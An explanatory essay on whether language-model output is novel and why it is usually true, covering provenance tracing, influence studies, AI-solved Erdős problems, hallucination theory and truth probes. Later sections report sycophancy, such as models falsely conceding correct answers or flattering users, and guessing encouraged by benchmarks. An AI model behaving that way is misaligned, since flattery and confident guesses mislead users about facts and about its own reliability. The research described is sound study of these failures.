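A language model can repeat part of its training text word for word, or put old content into new words. It may also combine known methods in a way nobody has tried, or reach a new result. A mathematics student can likewise copy out a proof, explain it in her own words, solve an exercise by combining methods from two chapters or, very occasionally, prove a theorem that isn't in any book.

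A new theorem can come from old methods, so whether the result is new and whether the methods are new are separate questions. The human-text account easily explains copies and paraphrases, and it can explain a new combination as made from parts that people supplied. It less clearly explains how a model could borrow a result that nobody had written down, or the reference of a name the model had just invented.

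### Counting new strings

A simple measure of novelty is the share of word sequences of a given length, such as five words, in a model's output that never occur in its corpus. In 2021 Tom McCoy and his colleagues used this measure in RAVEN, an early set of tests for novelty. The models they tested, including GPT-2, were less original than people in short sequences but at least as original in longer ones. The models also copied some very long passages.

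The comparison with people is necessary because long sequences are usually new. Most ten-word stretches of an ordinary email probably appear nowhere else.

The measure also says little about content. The table shows three sentences that a model trained on the two-capitals corpus might write.

| Sentence | New two-word sequences | New five-word sequences | New content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | no |
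| Madrid is the capital of France | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | yes, but false |
| The French capital is Paris | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | no |

The last sentence only repeats a fact from the corpus, although the two share no pair of neighbouring words. Every five-word stretch of the middle sentence comes from the corpus, but the sentence makes a claim that nobody wrote.

### Finding the source of a phrase

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for the source of a model's wording. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter version contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

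To search this much text in seconds, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. For each token in the model's answer, the tool finds where the text from that token onward would go in this list. The passage with the longest match must be next to that place, so the tool only has to check two neighbours. It then keeps the matches that are longest or contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows the user where they come from.

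When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool found a phrase from its story, "I'm going on an adventure", in fan fiction about hobbits. When OLMo solved a competition problem, the tool found one line of its calculation in the post-training data. The line gave the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210.

Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching a model's output did not necessarily cause it. Anyone choosing 4 things from 10 will write much the same line, and a model that had never seen the line could write it too.

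*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that OLMo's answers to moral questions in several languages had little word-for-word overlap with the training data. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's working, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is presumably only a few words long, so it could account for only a small share of the matches even if it were copied.

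A search for exact strings can also miss copying. If a model copies a line of code that multiplies "price" by "quantity" and renames the variables "a" and "b", the calculation stays the same but the string changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with names changed in this way. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

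### Answers and procedures

A better way to find out what an answer depends on would be to remove a document from the corpus, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Doing that for millions of documents would take too much computation. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect instead. They calculated how the model's weights would shift if a document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of the answer.

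In a model with only two weights, giving a document more emphasis might raise the first weight by 2 and leave the second unchanged. If each unit of the first weight adds 1 to the logarithm of the answer's probability, and each unit of the second adds 3, the document's influence is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. With billions of weights, the calculation relies on many approximations. As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a smaller set used for later training and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

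They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the corpus on which Cohere had pretrained both models. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest and how tall it is, and 40 questions that required simple mathematical reasoning, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

Ruis and colleagues found the answer in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents, so answers missing from the sample don't fully explain this result.

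Twenty of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. The highest-ranking documents for these often explained how to calculate a slope, either with the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁) or in computer code. Such documents were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same mathematical type. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked mathematical but needed no reasoning.

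Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from their corpus and applied them to new numbers, rather than retrieving stored answers. But the researchers sampled only a small part of the corpus, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant, and partly because a model would hardly need rare text to learn subtraction.

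For the larger model, the top-ranking documents held a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. This fits Ruis and colleagues' conclusion less well, because we might expect the opposite if reasoning draws on a broad range of documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual questions across more documents, but they say the result may be noise. They also left the later training out of the analysis and chose mathematical tasks that the models could already do reliably.

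The study counts against the idea that models answer everything by looking it up, but it fits the human-text account well. People wrote down the formula for a slope, and a model that has learned the formula can apply it to points that nobody has plotted.

### Reading sentences without their content words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words throughout an unpublished text with nonsense. "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which a language model translated as "He dragged a spare chair". They argue that this is hard to reconcile with the view that models are parrots or databases, since the meaning of "ghanc zawk" can't be looked up.

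Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested this more systematically in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*. They kept words such as "the" and "to", endings such as "-ed", and the punctuation. They replaced each content word with a random nonsense word, using the same replacement each time the word appeared in a passage. They then asked GPT-5.1 to translate 150 of these passages, taken from novels, screenplays and podcasts, into ordinary English.

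A program scored each translation by turning it and the original into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical texts. The scores averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. A random passage of the same genre scored 0.43 on average, so a score is not the percentage of words recovered. The translations were clearly closer to the originals than random passages would be, but many still differed a lot from them.

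The highest score, 0.99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*. The novel was in the model's training data, so the score may have come from memorisation. To see how much depended on memory, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in the training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The passages from training sources averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference wasn't statistically reliable, but nine pairs could easily be too few to detect a real one. One essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia extract on the same topic scored 0.54.

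The model's mistakes are also informative. One of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's original texts was a Reddit post asking whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. The model's version asked whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe, but it still had a couple who noticed the product next to similar ones in a shop, tried some at home, then read the label and found conflicting advice online. The grammar and the repeated nonsense words preserved the story but didn't show which food it was about.

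In a more extreme test, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a passage about American law with "BLANK" in place of every content word. The model's version was correctly about federal law overriding state law, and it correctly named Massachusetts, but it had cigarette packets where the original had hearing aids. Nothing left in the text could identify Massachusetts, so the model was presumably relying on what it had learned about American law, or on a memorized copy of the passage.

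This ability is evidence against plain copying, at least for the unpublished passages. It also somewhat supports the human-text account, because the small words left in the passage still carry traces of what the writer meant. Passages with a higher proportion of these words were easier to translate.

Performance also depended on training. Base models couldn't do the task at all, and only models trained to reason did it well. But base models are also bad at following instructions, and reasoning models can write out their working, so we can't tell from these results how much of the skill came from post-training.

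### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics is a stronger test, because its solution shouldn't be in the corpus. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found published solutions Bloom had missed, which was useful but involved no new mathematics.

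In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced a more careful test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site that he considered both important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It can't use the internet, but it can consult an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

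Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more, including problem 1, whose conjecture it disproved. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Altogether, the attempts cost over $220,000.

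These scores may understate what the models could prove in ordinary mathematical prose, because a proof can be far longer in Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

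Astra's five solutions are very unlikely to be copies. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), none of the tested models had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and nobody knew a solution to any of the problems until August. The 2025 episode shows that experts can overlook a published proof, but they are less likely to have missed one here because Bloom chose these problems partly for their significance.

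### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking.

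Some of these results have been checked much more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the main ones have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A Lean proof is strong evidence that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to decide whether the statement matches the problem in the title and whether the result is new or important.

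An OpenAI representative said the company released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit, so the corrections don't show that outsiders had checked the rest.

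The overlap with Bloom's list gives some outside evidence. By 29 October, Epoch listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's release. Epoch links to OpenAI's Lean proofs, which anyone can run again. The evidence is better for Astra's five solutions, because Epoch ran the attempts and the proof checker itself.

The most famous claims had much less support. International Business Times Australia reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the supposed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which computing problems are hard to solve even approximately. They also had not confirmed a claimed advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group had not endorsed the results.

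Checking is harder when experts can't follow the argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

### Old methods and new theorems

Every theorem follows from axioms, so a proof can consist entirely of familiar steps and still establish something nobody knew. The human-text account can therefore explain much of the mathematics of 2026. People developed the methods and wrote the papers that Astra could consult. They also wrote many proofs that combine methods, from which a model could learn how to look for combinations.

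Some evidence suggests that the models borrowed heavily. Before the October release, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing problems. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Separately, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas in its claimed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI denies this allegation.

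Mathematicians also build on recent papers, and a theorem can be new even if they fail to cite them. But borrowed ideas make the results weaker evidence that the methods were original. Still, nobody had written down which ideas would solve the problem, so the model, or the people directing it, had to find that out.

On the selection account, the search succeeded because something could reliably reject bad attempts. Developers can reward a model during training for proofs that pass a checker, though researchers still disagree about how much ability such training adds. A checker also helps after training. In Epoch's test, Astra could keep revising its work until a proof passed or it ran out of time or money.

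A checker can't make good ideas common, though. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, which would be very unlikely if it were trying steps at random. OpenAI's choice of what to publish from about 4,000 problems can't make good ideas common either, just as picking one good chatbot poem out of a hundred doesn't make good poems common.

Defenders of the representation account think the simplest explanation is that the model grasped the mathematics. Solving a hard new problem is about the best possible evidence of understanding in the ability sense. A correct proof isn't enough to establish understanding in the internal-model sense, because it doesn't show what happened inside the model during the search. Experiments like swapping "spider" for "ant" could help to show this, but that question about legs needed only one unstated step, whereas Astra's solutions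 took many hours of work.

The reader account is of little use in judging whether a proof is correct, since Lean accepts or rejects it without interpreting it. Readers matter more in judging whether the proof contains an idea. A system that produced an unreadable manuscript might have found a valid chain of steps without grasping why the theorem holds, or it might have grasped why and explained it badly.

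Another problem that AI solved in 2026 is a more encouraging example. The mathematician Will Brian had published a conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019 and failed several times to prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to write up the AI's solution for publication, possibly with further work inspired by its ideas. So at least one AI proof seems to have contained something a mathematician could understand and use, whether or not the model understood it.

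## Why the output is often true, and where it fails

The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof, but no program checks the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot. Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting text, yet if you ask when the Battle of Hastings took place, you will almost certainly get the right year, 1066. Prediction leads to true answers largely because people who get a fact wrong tend to get it wrong in different ways, so the right answer is usually the most common one in the text.

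Suppose 1,000 people write down the year of the Battle of Hastings and 100 get it wrong. The other 900 all write 1066, since there is only one right answer. The wrong answers scatter, so 1056, 1065, 1067 and 1166 might appear 25 times each. True statements also fit together. William the Conqueror took the English throne in 1066, reigned for nearly 21 years and died in 1087, so a model that has learned two of these facts can predict the third more easily. The year 1166 doesn't fit anything else people write about William, so a model could only learn it as an isolated exception.

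But this shows only that the true answer is the most probable one. A model that matched the 1,000 writers exactly would give 1066 a probability of 0.9, so one draw in ten would produce a wrong year, the same error rate as the writers. Context can reduce these errors, since a wrong date is less likely in an encyclopedia than in a hurried forum post. Making the program favour the most probable answer can also reduce them. If it always chose the most probable year, it would write 1066 every time, even if only 40% of the writers were right, as long as the other 60% were spread evenly over 30 wrong years, at 2% each.

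### Mistakes that people share

When many people make the same mistake, the most probable answer can be false. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a myth or misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. We would expect this from the human-text account, because a model that predicts human writing better also predicts the myths in it better.

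Resnik's argument about stereotypes also applies to misinformation. Training a model to predict text does not in itself distinguish a myth from an equally common fact. But the corpus contains clues about which sources are reliable. To predict both a medical textbook and a chain email about miracle cures, a model has to learn how they differ, and later training can then favour answers like the textbook's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which post-training reduced errors from common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

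### Answering at once or working it out

In a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Owain Evans tries to explain how models arrive at true answers. He distinguishes answers that a model gives immediately from those it gives after writing out its reasoning. His claims concern GPT-4 and Claude 3, and he describes some of them as speculative.

When someone asked GPT-3.5 whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, it immediately answered "No". Evans is confident that the model had not gone through the proof, which is over a hundred pages long. Most people who can state the theorem have never checked the proof either. Evans thinks such answers come from human texts that say the same thing, with more weight on texts that resemble reliable sources. If you then ask for reasons, the model may give good ones, but they didn't produce the answer.

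If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and is more likely to determine it. But the model can still give an answer that doesn't depend on the reasoning it wrote.

In Evans's simplified picture of the immediate kind of answer, the model takes a weighted vote among passages from the corpus, and the passages most relevant to the question count for more. Training for truthfulness gives extra weight to passages that resemble reliable sources. For example, if three encyclopedia articles with a weight of 3 each give one answer and five forum posts with a weight of 1 each give another, the encyclopedias' answer wins by 9 to 5. A model that works like this isn't parroting any single writer, and it can be more accurate than most of them, but it still fails when nearly all the passages are wrong.

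Evans himself says the picture is inaccurate, because models can solve elementary arithmetic problems that nobody has written down. They can also combine facts without writing out the steps. GPT-4 could sometimes tell which of two famous people was born first, but had trouble when the years were close. The spider experiment gives more direct evidence of such unwritten steps. But Evans points out that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically infer "B is A". The agreement among true statements therefore helps a model less than it would help a careful reader, who could check each fact against the others.

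The distinction also matters for the dispute between the selection and human-text accounts. Immediate answers depend heavily on what people have already written, while worked answers depend more on skills that training has strengthened. Worked answers have become more common since Evans wrote, because many chatbots now reason before they reply.

### What could correct the answer?

The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same thing whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a language model that writes it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. But if the amount of lead changes, the instrument's reading changes and the model's sentence does not. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses this example to argue that whether a model's words refer to the world is a separate question from whether the world can correct them.

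A model trained only on text still benefits from corrections that people made before training. Chemists found mistakes in their tables and published better ones, which are now in the training data. Reynolds calls this inherited constraint "derivative answerability". It depends on people having corrected their text to match the facts. Propagandists revise their text to persuade, so a model trained on propaganda inherits revisions that weren't made for accuracy. "Live answerability" requires a way for a new discrepancy to change the current answer, such as a search, a sensor, a test that runs the model's code, or a human reviewer.

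Reynolds expects a text-only model to do well where writing on a subject is plentiful, stable and repetitive, and badly on recent events, obscure sources, local observations and precise measurements. It should retain the general patterns of a field better than the exact details. It could discuss a branch of law competently and still invent quotations, case numbers or lists of authors. Looking up records should help prevent these inventions, but it can't supply a patient's blood pressure this morning.

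He proposes testing this idea with medical questions. Some would have answers in published guidelines, and others would require a new measurement from a patient. Search should mainly help with the first group, and a measuring tool with the second. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against Reynolds's distinction.

Reynolds reports no experiment that confirms these predictions. He also accepts that a simpler theory, on which models do better when they have the relevant information, predicts the same result in the medical test. His proposal about checkers could distinguish the theories better. Suppose a model gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong, and two checkers with the same information each misjudge 10 of the 100. The first checker misses 8 of the model's 10 errors. The second misses only 2, but wrongly objects to 8 correct answers. Reynolds predicts that a checker whose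 errors overlap less with the model's will be more useful for correction, provided it doesn't do too much harm to correct answers.

### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical explanation of why obscure facts lead language models to make errors. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

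Birthdays suit the argument because they follow no pattern, so knowing everyone else's doesn't help you work out Kalai's. Suppose a corpus has ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about those of two people with short obituaries. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, give a birthday that appears only once.

That share estimates what fraction of further questions will be about people the corpus doesn't cover. If we draw an eleventh statement from the same source, it is about somebody new exactly when it is a one-off, meaning that its subject appears only once among the eleven. If the statements come in random order, each of the eleven is equally likely to be a one-off. The chance that the last one is about somebody new therefore equals the expected share of one-offs among all eleven. In a large corpus, one more statement hardly changes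 that share, so we can estimate it from the statements we already have. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

If 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training data appear only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from that data. A model that always names a date can only guess on those questions, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Its overall error rate will be 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%, if it remembers every birthday it has read, and higher if it forgets some.

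The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this because text that mentions a birthday normally gives the date, even when the person is new to the model. If the model spreads its probability equally over 365 dates, its surprisal on the actual date is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If it more honestly puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest equally over the dates, it predicts the text worse, and its surprisal rises to about 15.2 bits.

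The theorem allows for both chance and abstaining. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

*s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of one-offs, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. For *s* = 0.2, *w* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, the bound is about 0.18 − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration, meaning a mismatch between a model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. It is the difference between two shares, in the model's output and in the training text, of the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*w*. A model that reproduced the birthdays it was trained on and otherwise output "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would give "I don't know" a probability of 1 in the 20% of cases where the corpus has a date the model wasn't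 trained on, so *δ* would be about 0.2 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because when the two shares differ, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss.

The result applies to calibrated base models and doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also assumes that the corpus contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that people ask about each person as often as the corpus mentions them. Errors in the corpus or alternative wordings would probably raise the error rate. The rate would fall if users asked mostly about Einstein and rise if they asked mostly about themselves.

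*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gave an earlier form of the result that left out prompts and the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of the earlier bounds gives no information once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of statements it leaves out, although Kalai and Vempala could remove this limit with a further assumption about probabilities. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for many kinds of formal language, a model that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

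Some experimental evidence also supports this. In 2025, Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns found that repeating a small part of the training data made models less calibrated but reduced their hallucinations by up to 40%.

### Recognising a true statement

Kalai and colleagues derive the birthday result from a more general comparison between writing true statements and recognising them. They imagine a test made up of equal numbers of true statements from the training distribution and random falsehoods. The model classifies a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above a threshold. Apart from small corrections and *δ*, the rate at which the model writes falsehoods is at least twice its error rate on this test. For an unseen birthday, nothing distinguishes the true date from the false ones, so the error rate on the test is about one half. Doubling that gives a falsehood rate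 of about 1, which means the model's guesses are nearly always wrong.

Language models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. The spelling was in the prompt, but the model handled the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. More text about people's birthdays would have helped a model give Kalai's correctly, but spelling out the word was enough to fix this mistake.

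### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but they still often guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame popular tests for this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

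"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. If *t* is 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% confident in its answer can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

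OpenAI's figures from 2025 show how accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of short and deliberately difficult factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Ranking the models by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

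This is an example of selection by developers' tests, which can influence how they train a model and which version they release. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists but don't measure how much of the guessing it causes. The comparison between the two OpenAI models also shows that a developer can reduce guessing when it chooses to.

### Approval and contact with the facts

Preference ratings can also reward inaccurate answers, because people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear. When Sharma and colleagues told Claude 1.3 that they didn't think its correct answers were right, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

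The problem can also get worse between versions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said one cause was a new training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target. Training on ratings makes a model sensitive to what raters approve of, which is itself a fact about the world. Fact-checking misses some sycophancy because, as Stone and Stojnić observe, fact-checkers traditionally set aside matters of opinion. ChatGPT called an essay "a stunning piece" without having read it, and by that practice the praise wouldn't count as a factual error.

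Rewards based on checking answers depend much less on approval, but a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still can't determine whether today's sales figure is right. In Reynolds's terms, the checker improves the finished model's inherited constraint but doesn't give it live access to the facts.

Search and other tools can supply that access, but search fails if its index is out of date, or if it returns only half of a record or a passage that merely resembles the answer. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

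Published error rates differ widely because they measure different things. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT and with web access, 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 with reasoning contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for its earlier model o3. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists judged about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The assistants could search the web, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent these errors.

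OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 mathematical manuscripts in its October 2026 release. That gives a minimum error rate of about 2.4%, because nobody had thoroughly checked all the rest. The 2025 models now have successors, so their error rates are better evidence of how much accuracy depends on the question and the tools than of how reliable current chatbots are.

### Signs of truth inside a model

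A model that guesses a birthday may still have some internal sign that it is guessing. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. With a suitable format, the larger models' estimates were well calibrated, so roughly 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be true were correct. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were less reliable there.

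Post-training can worsen this calibration. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its accuracy before reinforcement learning and further from it afterwards.

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in Llama 2's internal vectors that separated true from false statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in. When they shifted these vectors along that direction, the model tended to treat false statements as true, or true statements as false.

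The same year, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two earlier methods of reading a model's beliefs from its activity. Probes that did well on simple statements often failed when the researchers added "not". A probe that gets "Paris is the capital of France" right and "Paris is not the capital of France" wrong is probably detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as a familiar pairing of words. A probe trained only on facts that everyone accepts may also learn to detect what people believe, including popular misconceptions, instead of what is true, and the results wouldn't show which it had learned.

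Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to reflect whether a name is familiar more than whether a statement is true. Other activity makes the model decline questions by default, and the activity for familiar names suppresses it. When the researchers asked which sport a made-up person called Michael Batkin played, the model declined to answer. When they artificially turned on the activity for familiar names, it usually answered chess. A hallucination can therefore occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model hasn't learned the fact in question.

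### The charge of indifference

In their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's falsehoods. A Language Log post with the same title traces their use of "bullshit" to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the liar, who misrepresents the facts or what he believes about them, from the bullshitter, who misrepresents what he is up to. The bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true, so some of them may be.

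As The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit* explains, Hicks and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit requires an intention to deceive people about what the speaker is doing, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth. They think ChatGPT clearly produces at least the soft kind. In a recorded discussion hosted by the University of Arkansas, a defender of this view says that models without minds are soft bullshitters by definition, because they can't care about the truth. If models turned out to have minds, the defender adds, the charge would be more serious, because they would be deceiving us on purpose.

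That definition seems too broad. A thermometer can't care about the temperature either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues can reply that people design thermometers to be accurate, whereas they design language models to produce convincing text. This is a fair description of pretraining, and of training that rewards whatever raters find convincing. It fits less well when developers reward correct answers or connect a model to a calculator.

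Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that a model can bullshit, meaning it can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that a model with suitable guardrails need not do so. By her standard, many of the immediate answers Evans describes would be bullshit even when correct. So would many human answers about Fermat's Last Theorem, although the people giving them may well care about the truth.

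Reynolds thinks a model needs some way for the facts to affect its answers, not a better attitude. His diagnosis is more useful for predicting errors than the charge that models are indifferent to truth. An indifferent model would presumably be as indifferent to Einstein's birthday as to Kalai's, so indifference can't explain why it usually gets the first right and the second wrong. The charge is more useful as a warning to readers, who would normally take a fluent, confident answer as a sign that someone had tried to get it right.

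### Where each account expects errors

Each of the four accounts explains some of these errors, though the reader account gives little basis for predicting which statements will be false.

| Account | Where it predicts errors | What researchers and users have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Where training or testing rewards something other than truth | o4-mini guessed at almost every SimpleQA question it couldn't answer; a GPT-4o update flattered its users |
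| Human-text | Where writing is scarce, out of date, or wrong in the same way | DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays; larger models repeated more misconceptions on TruthfulQA |
| Reader | Where readers give vague or confident text too much credit; no prediction about which facts will be wrong | Guinzburg at first accepted ChatGPT's praise, then caught the quotations it had invented |
| Representation | Where the model's internal state is missing, inaccurate or unused | Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a sport when researchers made a name seem familiar; the taxi model planned impossible routes through Manhattan |
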